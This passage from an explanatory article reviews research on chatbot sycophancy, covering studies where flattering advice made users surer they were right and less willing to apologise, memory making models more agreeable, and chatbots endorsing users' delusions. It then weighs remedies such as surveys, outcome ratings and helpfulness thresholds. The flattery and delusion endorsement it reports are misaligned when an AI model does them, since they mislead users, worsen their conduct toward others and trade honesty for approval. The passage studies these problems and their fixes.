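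Agreeable advice about a conflict also made people more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, according to a study that Stanford researchers published in *Science* (Stanford, 2026). Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that they were also less willing to apologise or make amends. They nevertheless rated the flattering chatbots higher in quality, trusted them more, and often described them as fair and honest, the last of these according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*.

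Short experiments may understate sycophancy in daily use. Researchers at Penn State had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks and found that the context of past conversations made four of five models more agreeable. OpenAI has also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Claims that chatbots capture their users go further than this evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or addiction. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions linked to AI, cites a finding that conversations tend to continue when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. The endorsement may keep people talking, or people with strong delusions may talk for longer and draw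 out more endorsements. Semafor mentions an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that chatbots tend to move people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement, though a chatbot could do that on public questions and still take the user's side in a quarrel.

### Which remedies would work?

To deal with misleading clicks, YouTube asked viewers afterwards whether they were satisfied. Surveys like this catch choices people regret on reflection, such as eating crisps, but they work much less well for flattery. In the Stanford study, people who had received flattering advice were satisfied with it on reflection and thought it objective, so they would have rated the conversation well in a survey at the end. Satisfaction surveys may therefore fail for chatbots even though they work for recommenders, and developers who adopt them will solve only part of the problem.

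Questions about particular qualities may do better than questions about satisfaction. In the experiment with 500 people, those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, and ratings of usefulness didn't favour the sycophantic one. Researchers can also give the choice real consequences, as in the restaurant study of conjoint analysis. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing that the choice would be carried out for a random 1% of them. This makes people take the choice more seriously, but they may still prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

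If users rate a chatbot's advice after they know how it turned out, their ratings can reflect whether it was wrong. But if a user has had fifty conversations in the meantime, it is hard to tell which reply led to the result. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from single replies, though they hope to train on them eventually. Training on retention would also reward flattery, because people return to flattering chatbots. Asking about the outcome of one piece of advice would be more informative, but developers have published little on doing this at scale.

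A developer can also limit the influence of approval. Milli had earlier worked on a way for recommenders to use passive engagement only so far as it predicts what people say they value. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbot developers count hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough. In the example of the frank and flattering answers, a minimum score of 3 on the primary signal would exclude the flattering answer however much users liked it. With a weighted sum, enough approval can always make up for bad advice. The minimum works only if the primary signal gives bad advice a low score, and Sharma and colleagues' results show that raters comparing answers can favour agreement just as users do.

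Developers can reduce some of this flattery without retraining the model. Lee describes simulations at Georgia Tech in which instructing eight models not to reinforce users' beliefs just to please them cut their endorsements of delusions by 74%. Having the models also check their own answers raised the reduction to 77%. The tests covered 1,280 conversations, all with simulated users. A company that adopts such an instruction may find, as Hall and Hart did, that people enjoy the result less and are less keen to come back.
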